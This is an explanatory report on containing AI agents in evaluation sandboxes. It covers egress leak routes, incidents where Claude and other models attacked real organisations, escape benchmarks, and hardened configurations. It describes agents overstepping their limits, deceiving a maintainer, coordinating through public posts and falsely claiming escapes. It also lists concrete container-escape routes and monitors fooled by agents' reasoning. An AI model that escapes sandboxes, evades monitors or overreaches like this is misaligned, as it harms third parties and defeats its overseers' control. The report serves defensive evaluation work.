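| No network | Nothing outside the exercise | Command output and result files, which the harness carries out |
| Model API only | The model's provider | Text and files sent to the provider, and any web requests the provider makes for the model |
| Package proxy | An internal package server | The names of requested packages, and whatever the server stores or forwards |
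| Allowlist | A list of approved outside sites | Uploads to those sites, and requests that those sites can be made to send |
| Open | Everything | Everything |

Disabling network access is simple for a single container, but a hacking exercise usually needs a private network of several machines, and each machine is a possible route to the internet. If a target has its own internet connection, an agent that breaks into the target can use that connection, no matter how well the operator has restricted the agent's own container.

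**Model API only** suits agents whose own program runs inside the sandbox, as many coding agents' programs do. The provider's address serves all its customers, so a firewall that checks only addresses cannot distinguish the operator's account from a stranger's. Anthropic's desktop assistant could therefore upload a user's documents to an attacker's account. A proxy outside the sandbox can prevent this by replacing any key the agent supplies with the operator's. Some providers also offer web search through the same API. Their servers fetch the pages, so the sandbox's firewall cannot block those requests, and the operator has to turn the search tool off separately.

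A package proxy lets an agent get software without direct internet access, but OpenAI's agents used one to exchange messages and to get around the network restrictions.

An allowlist limits where traffic goes but usually does little to restrict what it contains. Many approved sites accept uploads from anyone with an account, so an agent allowed to download code from a public code-hosting site can often publish there too.

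Name lookups can leak data under any of the restricted settings. Before a program connects to a site by name, it sends the name to a resolver to get the site's numerical address. The resolver may forward the lookup to a name server run by the domain's owner, who can then read every name looked up under that domain, including any data the name contains. Blocking the connection that would normally follow doesn't prevent the leak, because the lookup happens first. On some hosts, Docker's built-in resolver forwarded lookups to outside servers even from "internal" networks, which should have no outside connection, until Docker fixed the flaw (CVE-2024-29018) in 2024. The operator can prevent such leaks by giving the sandbox a resolver that answers only for a fixed list of names and forwards no other lookups.

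Filters can also let through traffic they are meant to block. When traffic is encrypted, a simple filter can read the site name that the program sends at the start of the connection but not the request that follows. If many sites share the same servers, the site that responds can differ from the one named. A filter that checks only the first address can miss a redirect to another one, and a firewall with rules only for IPv4, the older internet addressing system, leaves IPv6 traffic unrestricted.

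An allowlist can fail even when the sandbox contacts only approved servers, as a case from October 2026 shows. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw that the security startup AIR found in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial service for running code in isolation. Servers sometimes contact another address when they process a digital certificate. AIR designed a certificate that caused an approved server to send a request to an attacker's server, and that request could carry data from the sandbox.

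AIR's co-founder told Smalley that Vercel needed time to develop a patch. He had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. AIR is a security company with an interest in the problem it describes. Its finding concerns data leaking out, which is much less than general internet access.

### Four incidents with one evaluation partner

In four incidents, the first in January 2026, Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them on 30 July and named Irregular as the partner that built the exercises. Anthropic disclosed the fourth on 9 September.

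Each exercise asked the model to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a flag. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular, had left internet access open. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products. The incidents involved seven runs, each with a single agent that worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

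| Model | Runs | Route to the internet | What ended the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The same exit that the internal research model used | The run used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Directly from its container | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Credentials found in the exercise | The session timed out |
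| Internal research model | 1 | Through the target machines, which were online | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

In at least two of these incidents, the agent reached outside networks through other machines in the exercise, so blocking outbound traffic from its own container would not have been enough to stop it.

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic analysed in most depth, the agent attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of all users of that company's application, read private chats and deleted an account. The agent attacked this company in all four runs, and across them it obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data. It also found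 accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

During the exercise, Mythos 5 read a document that said an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, so the agent decided to publish a malicious package under the name and wait for the employee's machine to install it.

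To publish on PyPI, the agent needed an email address, and email providers required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then tried to buy one by using payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. It took more than a thousand actions before it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the company's live database.

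The internal research model lost its target midway because the exercise automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for it and reached the public internet. After lengthy tests, it wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, mistook nearby machines for other contestants' targets, and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application. It downloaded files and installed a remote-control script before it realised the company was real.

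The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run, but an error in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. It eventually reached a third party's machine, found a password in a file there and became the machine's administrator. It then collected more credentials and read one person's private information.

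### Searching for other cases

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and found the first three incidents the next day. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The January incident had gone undetected for about six months.

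The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and it found known break-ins in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate does not measure how often an agent with an open connection and a blocked task will attack a third party, because the total includes runs in which the agent may never have found or needed the connection. Four of the six runs also came from a single exercise, so they are closer to one event than to four.

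The search missed the Opus 4.6 incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic had used an agent because there were so many records and it wanted to publish quickly. Staff noticed the missed runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is to investigate the incidents independently.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, logs from subagents (agents that other agents start) and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of them. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

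The wider search makes it unlikely that Anthropic's records hold many more cases as obvious as these. The search is weaker evidence about subtle cases, because a model's written reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, apparently because it accepted the agent's claim that everything was simulated. It flagged about half of them when the reasoning was removed.

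### What the open connection explains

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had told the models they were offline, and Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable that they took real systems for simulations. On 31 August, Anthropic listed two faults in the models alongside its own security failures, and by September it had a more detailed case for both faults. The first, it said, was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second was recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims in July about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

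Anthropic believes the attacks would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, since the agents needed the open internet connection to reach every victim.

The false statement in the prompt explains less of the models' behaviour. It could account for what Mythos 5 and the internal research model did, since both described the internet as simulated. But Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with real users, and the early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation. The latter two models seem to have assumed that any system they could reach was part of the exercise.

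Anthropic tested Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation by showing separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be probable signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence when it was not in the middle of the task.

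Next, Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to the malicious package. When Anthropic added signs that the network was real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

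Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence:

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it reading without changing anything |
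| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

A clear statement of scope might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but it would be a poor substitute for a firewall. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its limits immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so an instruction in the opening prompt would have come long before the harmful step. An early instruction might still have kept the agent from working toward that step, but the replays did not test this.

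In July, Anthropic cited the internal research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign that newer models behave more responsibly. By September, Anthropic had replayed the run from that decision, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky. But when Anthropic gave the model a command to end an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target. The dead target and the lack of a way to quit were also operational faults, unrelated to the network.

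These replays have limits. In the longer ones, another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses. AI graders classified most of the results, and the replays began when the agent was well into its task. But several kinds of test supported the same new conclusion, which is less flattering to Anthropic's product than the old one. The July account seems right about how the agents got out, but too generous about what they did next.

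### Access that AISI granted deliberately

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes similar behaviour by agents that AISI had deliberately given internet access. AISI did this so that the agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. It had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what it had left behind.

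In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent people messages and files to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

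One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. Open egress therefore connected AISI's sandboxes to one another as well as to the outside, because agents can share information through any public site that accepts posts, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory's storage.

AISI noticed the agents' activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic to Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran.

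The agents had permission to use the internet and used it for things AISI had not foreseen. They did not escape, and the network was not, strictly speaking, misconfigured. A firewall that worked perfectly would have let the traffic through, because AISI had allowed it. The case therefore undercuts the idea that Mythos 5 behaved badly only because someone had wrongly told it that it was offline. But AISI cannot say when the agents understood that their actions were real. Errors in some of its prompts also made the agents think the task had no legitimate solution, although agents overstepped in other runs where they had the instructions they needed.

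AISI says it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities improved. It already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and now plans to build them into its cyber ranges. Anyone who wants internet access for an evaluation will have to justify it.

### Other companies and ordinary websites

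In early August, Meta said that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Irregular had also built the environments in Anthropic's four incidents, which suggests that a weakness at the contractor affected more than one customer, though the misconfigured setting may have differed each time. In September, Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express put the number of companies at three.

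Agents can also cause trouble on ordinary websites. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour that the company had seen:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.
- It worked around restrictions to get data that required a token or a fee.
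- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and reports that they had minimal effects.

In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026), one of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On 18 July, the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

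An allowlist would not have prevented this, because it would have included the police site, which the model had been given to work on. The operator needs to control what the agent does at an address. A proxy that can read the traffic could allow requests that fetch a page and block those that submit a form, although some badly designed sites change their data when a page is fetched. Saved copies of websites are safer, since submitting a form on a copy sends nothing to the real site. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access entirely in its internal evaluations.

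## How often agents find and use these weaknesses

Incidents are a poor guide to how often agents exploit these weaknesses, because operators miss some of them and often don't know how many similar runs ended without trouble. Controlled tests give better rates, as long as readers distinguish between whether an agent can escape a weak sandbox when told to and whether it reaches outside when given only an ordinary task. An agent may be able to escape almost any weak container but rarely try.

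### When someone tells the agent to escape

SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at the University of Oxford and AISI released in March 2026, measures agents' ability to escape containers. The agent must retrieve a flag from a file on the virtual machine that encloses each test container. It has a shell, usually as root, and a connection to the virtual machine and the internet, but no search tool. The researchers tell the agent in the prompt that it is in a container and may do whatever the challenge requires, but not which weakness the container has.

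Of the 18 tasks, four involve orchestration (Kubernetes and related software), eight involve the container runtime and its settings, and six involve the kernel. Eight tasks use misconfigurations and ten use known vulnerabilities. Marchand and colleagues ran each model five times on every task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per run. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, and two others rated them independently.

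| Difficulty | Tasks | Weaknesses | Successful runs by Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | Privileged container, mounted Docker socket, writable host directory, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, shared process namespace, service account that can create pods | 30 of 30 |
| 3 | 7 | CAP_SYS_MODULE, CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH, and five known flaws in runc and the kernel | 14 of 35 |
| 4–5 | 5 | Harder known flaws in Kubernetes-related software and the kernel | 0 of 25 |

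The run counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 49% of its runs overall, 40% at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5, so it must have succeeded in every run of the six easiest tasks, all of which are misconfigurations. GPT-5 did about as well, with 50% overall and the same rates on the harder levels. The 0% rates don't rule out occasional success, because 25 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 11%.

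Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of runs and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. They often managed the most direct escapes but fell behind on tasks that required adapting or compiling an exploit.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of runs, far below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened the model's skills as an agent, but its refusals may also explain the low score. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and about 46% of its runs contained language that resembled a refusal. In 92% of its failures, it stopped using its tools before the budget ran out, whereas Opus 4.5 never did. A low score can therefore reflect a tendency to refuse as well as a lack of skill, and a different prompt might overcome that tendency.

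Some agents also claimed escapes that had not happened. DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 87% of its failed runs, and in one run it submitted 94 wrong flags. The benchmark does not count these claims because it accepts only the exact flag. Anyone investigating a suspected escape should look for evidence on the host rather than rely on the agent's account.

### What more tokens and hints change

Average success across many different tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for a long time and then succeed, so its failure in a short test does not show that a sandbox will hold during a longer run.

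Many runs cost about $1 at the prices of the time, so an attacker could afford hundreds of attempts. Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, so a person who reviews transcripts at the end of the day would find most of these escapes long after they were over.

Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness each container had, to separate finding a weakness from exploiting it. Both models did much better with the hint when they had fewer than 100,000 tokens, so finding the weakness was the main obstacle early in a run. With more tokens, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 gathers useful information about its surroundings while it searches, and that a hint may narrow its search too soon.

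Outside a benchmark, an agent could get the same kind of help from a configuration file, a published bug report or another agent's notes. OpenAI's agents shared such notes during the July 2026 attack.

Hints can help even a weak model escape a container. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench* describes a separate set of 15 challenges, seven of which ask the agent to escape from a weakened container. The prompts suggested techniques and file paths. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all escaped from the same five containers, and GPT-4o-mini took 45 seconds when the Docker socket was mounted. All three models failed the other two challenges. One required loading a kernel module, but the container lacked the files needed to build it, and the other required a complicated escape through control groups.

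SandboxBench also includes an ordinary Docker container with no deliberate weakness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not escape it. This is a useful control because every SandboxEscapeBench task contains a deliberate weakness. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is far behind current models, so its failure is weak evidence of what they could do.

### From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

Marchand and colleagues give two overall figures for Opus 4.5, 49% in the original results and 56% in a later update. The first is probably the share of runs that succeeded, since it matches 44 successes in 90 runs. The second is probably the share of tasks solved at least once, since it matches 10 of the 18 tasks. The update also compares the 56% with the result for Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once, and this suggests that the 56% counts tasks too.

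On that reading, Opus 4.5 solved four of the seven level-3 tasks and never solved the other three. Retries help only where an agent has some chance of success. If Opus 4.5 had had a 40% chance per attempt on every level-3 task, it would have had a 92% chance of solving each one within five attempts, and it would probably have solved at least six.

Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, solved 56% of the tasks. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced less than five months later, in April 2026, solved 100%. Some of that increase may come from a larger token budget, since Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times Opus 4.5's limit.

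| Model | Failed runs | Failures in which the sandbox crashed | Success rate, assuming 90 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

The agents caused the crashes themselves while trying destructive exploits. Kernel exploits tended to bring down the whole virtual machine, while exploits against the runtime tended to disable only the container. Either way, the agent could no longer run commands. The median crash came 11% of the way through the transcript.

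Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. This is a fair way to score escapes, but it makes the success rate an imperfect measure of ability. Mythos Preview never ran out of tokens or approaches to try while the sandbox was intact, and it might have escaped in some of its 14 failures with a more reliable exploit.

### Escape routes the designers missed

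Two of the four unintended routes that Marchand and colleagues found used default SSH credentials and did not involve the container's kernel restrictions. The team had built the virtual machines with Vagrant, a tool whose standard machine images come with a publicly known user name, password and SSH key. One agent guessed the password and logged in to the virtual machine over the network. Another recalled that the private key was public, downloaded it and used it to log in. Vagrant normally replaces the key when a machine first starts, but a line in the configuration had turned this off.

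In both cases, the agent could reach the virtual machine through Docker's bridge network, and the machine accepted a credential that anyone could look up. An audit of the container's privileges, capabilities and mounts would have found nothing wrong.

The other two routes used kernel flaws that belonged to different tasks. For a task about network packets, the designers had installed an old kernel that also had a flaw in eBPF, the modern version of BPF. An agent used that flaw because it was easier to exploit. In a task about eBPF, Opus 4.5 checked the kernel's version and chose Dirty COW, a well-known flaw from 2016, ignoring a ready-made eBPF exploit in a shared directory.

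The team closed both SSH routes, removed eBPF from one kernel, and removed an unneeded capability from one container. It found the SSH routes by reading transcripts of successful escapes, which it could identify by the flag. Ordinary evaluations have no such marker for runs in which an agent logs in to the host.

AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* uses one such route to illustrate how easily gaps appear even when security-conscious teams design the setup. The designers were specialists who expected an attack on the container, but they left a default password on the machine hosting it.

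### When the agent has only an ordinary task

Anthropic built Siren to test whether agents escape a weak sandbox without being told to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help the agent finish the task.

Anthropic's Siren test uses 26 sandboxes, including Docker containers, gVisor and virtual machines. The agent's task might be ordinary software development or system administration. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service, and the agent never receives permission to leave the sandbox. Some prompts add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the cost of failure. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the combinations produce more than 1,700 fixed scenarios,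 and that Anthropic ran six of its models on them without the safeguards in its released products. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that a hardened outer sandbox contains any agent that gets out.

Siren has three measures:

- **Reaching outside** means that the agent accessed something beyond the sandbox or tried to.
- **Use** means that it then used what it found.
- **Misaligned use** means that no reasonable reading of the task allowed that use.

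An agent repairing a failed software deployment might discover that it can open a directory on the host. Opening the directory counts as reaching outside the container. If the agent finds another team's password there and logs in with it to finish the repair, the login counts as use and is misaligned unless something in the task could reasonably have justified it.

The newest models that Anthropic tested, Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside the container in 21–32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%, so at most about 8% of the times they reached outside ended in misaligned use. The rate of misaligned use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

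A second Anthropic test, with more than 1,800 scenarios, showed a similar improvement. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. 杨 reports that Anthropic does not fully know why the newer models do better, though its researchers think training on examples with explicit boundaries may have contributed.

Agents rarely make misaligned use of what they find outside the container, but they reach outside more often, and that alone can cause problems. If an agent opens a directory of test answers but does not use them, the evaluator still cannot be sure its score is valid. A failed attempt to exploit a weakness can also crash the host.

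### How much depends on the prompt

When Anthropic removed the deadlines and cost warnings that put pressure on the agent, the rate of reaching outside changed by at most six percentage points. The rate depended far more on text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine and text that told it to search thoroughly and report what it had checked. Removing these lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

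In some of the cases that Siren records as reaching outside the container, the agent may therefore have been taking a broad instruction literally. This does not make the behaviour safe, because operators often write such instructions. An operator might naturally tell an agent in a disposable container "You have full control of this machine", and the agent may apply that to whatever the container exposes.

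Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six boundary rules to the system prompt, the instructions that an agent receives before its task. One rule was to stop and say so if the task required something the agent did not have. These additions lowered every model's rate of reaching outside the sandbox, by 68–96%, and the newest models' rates fell to about 2% or less. A fall from 21% or more to 2% is a reduction of at least 90%, so the 68% reduction was probably in one of the two older models.

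Giving the agent a tool for reporting sandbox weaknesses lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Anthropic also tested auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. With the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, the models reached outside the sandbox in 0–3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

Anthropic had weakened every sandbox in Siren, so the test measures what rules add when the sandbox is already flawed. It cannot support Faisal's conclusion from these results that clear rules "do more than any wall." According to 杨, Anthropic says these measures do not replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

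### Agents that suspect a test

The newer models may have behaved better in Siren than they would in real work because they suspected they were being tested. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself raises this possibility.

Anthropic has measured such suspicion in its general behaviour audits. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The score passed Anthropic's threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of this awareness on the model's behaviour.

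A rough calculation suggests that a rise in awareness of this size could not explain the improvement in Siren. If awareness always prevented misaligned use and the audit figures applied to Siren, the share of unaware runs would fall from 65% with Mythos 5.1 to 57% with Mythos 5.2, reducing misaligned use by about an eighth. The actual reduction was about seven eighths or more. However, the audit figures may not apply to Siren, because a sandbox with a convenient password just outside it may look much more like a test than the average audit scenario does, particularly to a newer model.

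Suspecting a simulation can also make an agent behave worse, if it decides that nobody real can be hurt. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied simulated replicas of the AISI evaluation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

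### What neither benchmark measures

SandboxEscapeBench and Siren both start with a weakness that the designers put in place. The chance of a crossing in real use also depends on how many sandboxes have such a weakness, which neither benchmark measures. A company that mounted the Docker socket in every sandbox would face a much higher risk than one that forgot a single mounted socket, even if both ran the same model.

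SandboxEscapeBench tests only known weaknesses, whereas OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a zero-day. The benchmark has no monitoring, so an agent gains nothing from stealth. It also counts only escapes to the host, so an agent that left messages on a package server or sent data to an outside website would score zero. The agent in AISI's OpenClaw experiment, which identified its operators without leaving its sandbox, would also score zero.

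Siren covers more kinds of crossing, but its published results are only for Claude models, whose developer designed the test. Each scenario involves only one agent. Neither benchmark shows what happens when hundreds of agents can exchange discoveries.

### From one run to a thousand

Even a small risk per run becomes large when an operator launches many runs. If each run has a chance p of crossing a boundary and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one crossing in n runs is

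1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The expression in brackets is the chance that one run stays inside. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n runs do. With p = 0.5% and n = 1,000, that chance is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one crossing is 99.3%, and the operator should expect about five crossings.

| Chance per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39.4% | 99.3% | Over 99.99% |
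| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Large evaluations are well within this range. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. To keep the chance of even one crossing in 1,000 runs below 1%, an operator would need to hold the risk per run to about 1 in 100,000.

No test of ordinary size can confirm a risk that low. When n independent runs produce no crossings, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a model with no misaligned use in 1,700 Siren scenarios, that upper limit is about 0.18%. At that rate, the chance of at least one case in 1,000 runs would be more than 80%. Siren's scenarios also share 26 sandboxes, so they provide less assurance than 1,700 fully independent runs would.

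The value of p also varies widely with the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an AISI test in which Mythos 5 overstepped in about one in five runs. Anthropic's first search of its own records found break-ins in about 1 run in 23,500. An operator who used either figure for a different kind of evaluation could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

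Real runs are seldom independent, because they share configuration files, tasks and servers. Suppose runs come in batches of 1,000, and one batch in 200 has a badly misconfigured sandbox. Every run in that batch crosses the sandbox boundary, and no run in any other batch does. The average risk per run is 0.5%, but each batch has a 0.5% chance of containing 1,000 crossings and otherwise contains none. An operator who sees no crossings for months may not have reached a bad batch yet.

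A rate measured on isolated agents will also be too low for agents that can tell one another what they have found.

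## Safer configurations, their costs and how they are tested

A mistake in one configuration file can create the same weakness in every run of an evaluation, and correcting the file removes it from all of them. Suppose an agent must repair a web application in an evaluation that repeats the task 500 times. The container has all six weaknesses, and the task's author had an ordinary reason for each.

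The application's tests start a database in Docker, so the author mounted the host's Docker socket. The test data came as a disk image, which the author tried to mount by adding CAP_SYS_ADMIN. AppArmor blocked the mount, so the author turned on the privileged flag and forgot to remove the capability. The author also mounted the whole task directory as writable and put one package-server login with upload permission in an environment variable for all 500 runs, and nobody configured the network.

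| Weakness | Task need that led to it | Replacement | What the replacement costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker socket | The tests start a database | The harness starts the database before the run, on a private network | Someone has to rewrite the tests to use a fixed address; the agent can still attack the database |
| Privileged flag | Mounting the disk image | A trusted job unpacks the data and builds it into the container image | A larger image, which needs rebuilding when the data change |
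| CAP_SYS_ADMIN | The first attempt to mount the disk image | Nothing; the author deletes it, along with any default capabilities the task does not use | Some software may not install until the author restores a default; the container still shares the host's kernel |
| Writable task directory | Loading the source code and saving the repair | The harness copies the code in and one patch out, then tests the patch in a fresh container | Time and disk space for copying; the patch is still untrusted code |
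| Shared package-server login | Installing libraries | A proxy outside the sandbox adds a separate read-only login for each run, and the server offers a fixed collection | One more service to protect; the agent cannot get packages outside the collection |
| Open egress | Downloading libraries | The firewall blocks everything except that proxy | The agent cannot read online documentation, so its score may understate what it could do with web access |

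The corrections depend on one another. Removing only the privileged flag leaves the agent with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which was redundant while the flag granted every capability. Removing both still leaves the agent able to create a new privileged container through the Docker socket. Correcting five of the six settings may therefore leave the host as exposed as before.

Most of these replacements take some of the author's time but very little computation. Closing the network is the exception, because it can change what the evaluation measures.

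### A container inside a virtual machine

The corrected container would still not hold an agent that can exploit the host's kernel. The operator can run the container inside a virtual machine and keep the firewall and a credential broker (the proxy that holds the real keys) outside that machine.

If the container runs inside a virtual machine, with the firewall and the broker outside it, an agent that escapes the container must still get past the hypervisor. Even as root in the guest, it cannot edit the firewall's rules or read the broker's keys.

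If two layers each failed independently in 1% of runs, both would fail in 1 run in 10,000. But one setting can open several layers at once. If the operator shares a host directory with the virtual machine and mounts it in the container, the agent can reach the host's files without breaking either layer.

AISI's Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit treats isolation from the host and isolation from the network as separate choices. It has plug-ins for Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox, which runs virtual machines. A virtual machine with unrestricted outbound network access is strongly isolated from the host but not from the network.

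Anthropic isolates the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, its desktop assistant, with six main mechanisms. Two of them work outside the guest kernel, so they should hold even if the agent becomes root in the guest. The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine gets a token with narrow permissions for one session. The token can expire or be cancelled without affecting the user's own login.

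An exercise in February 2026 shows why Anthropic keeps credentials out of reach. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Blocking the upload or hiding the file would have protected the credentials regardless of how the model interpreted the prompt.

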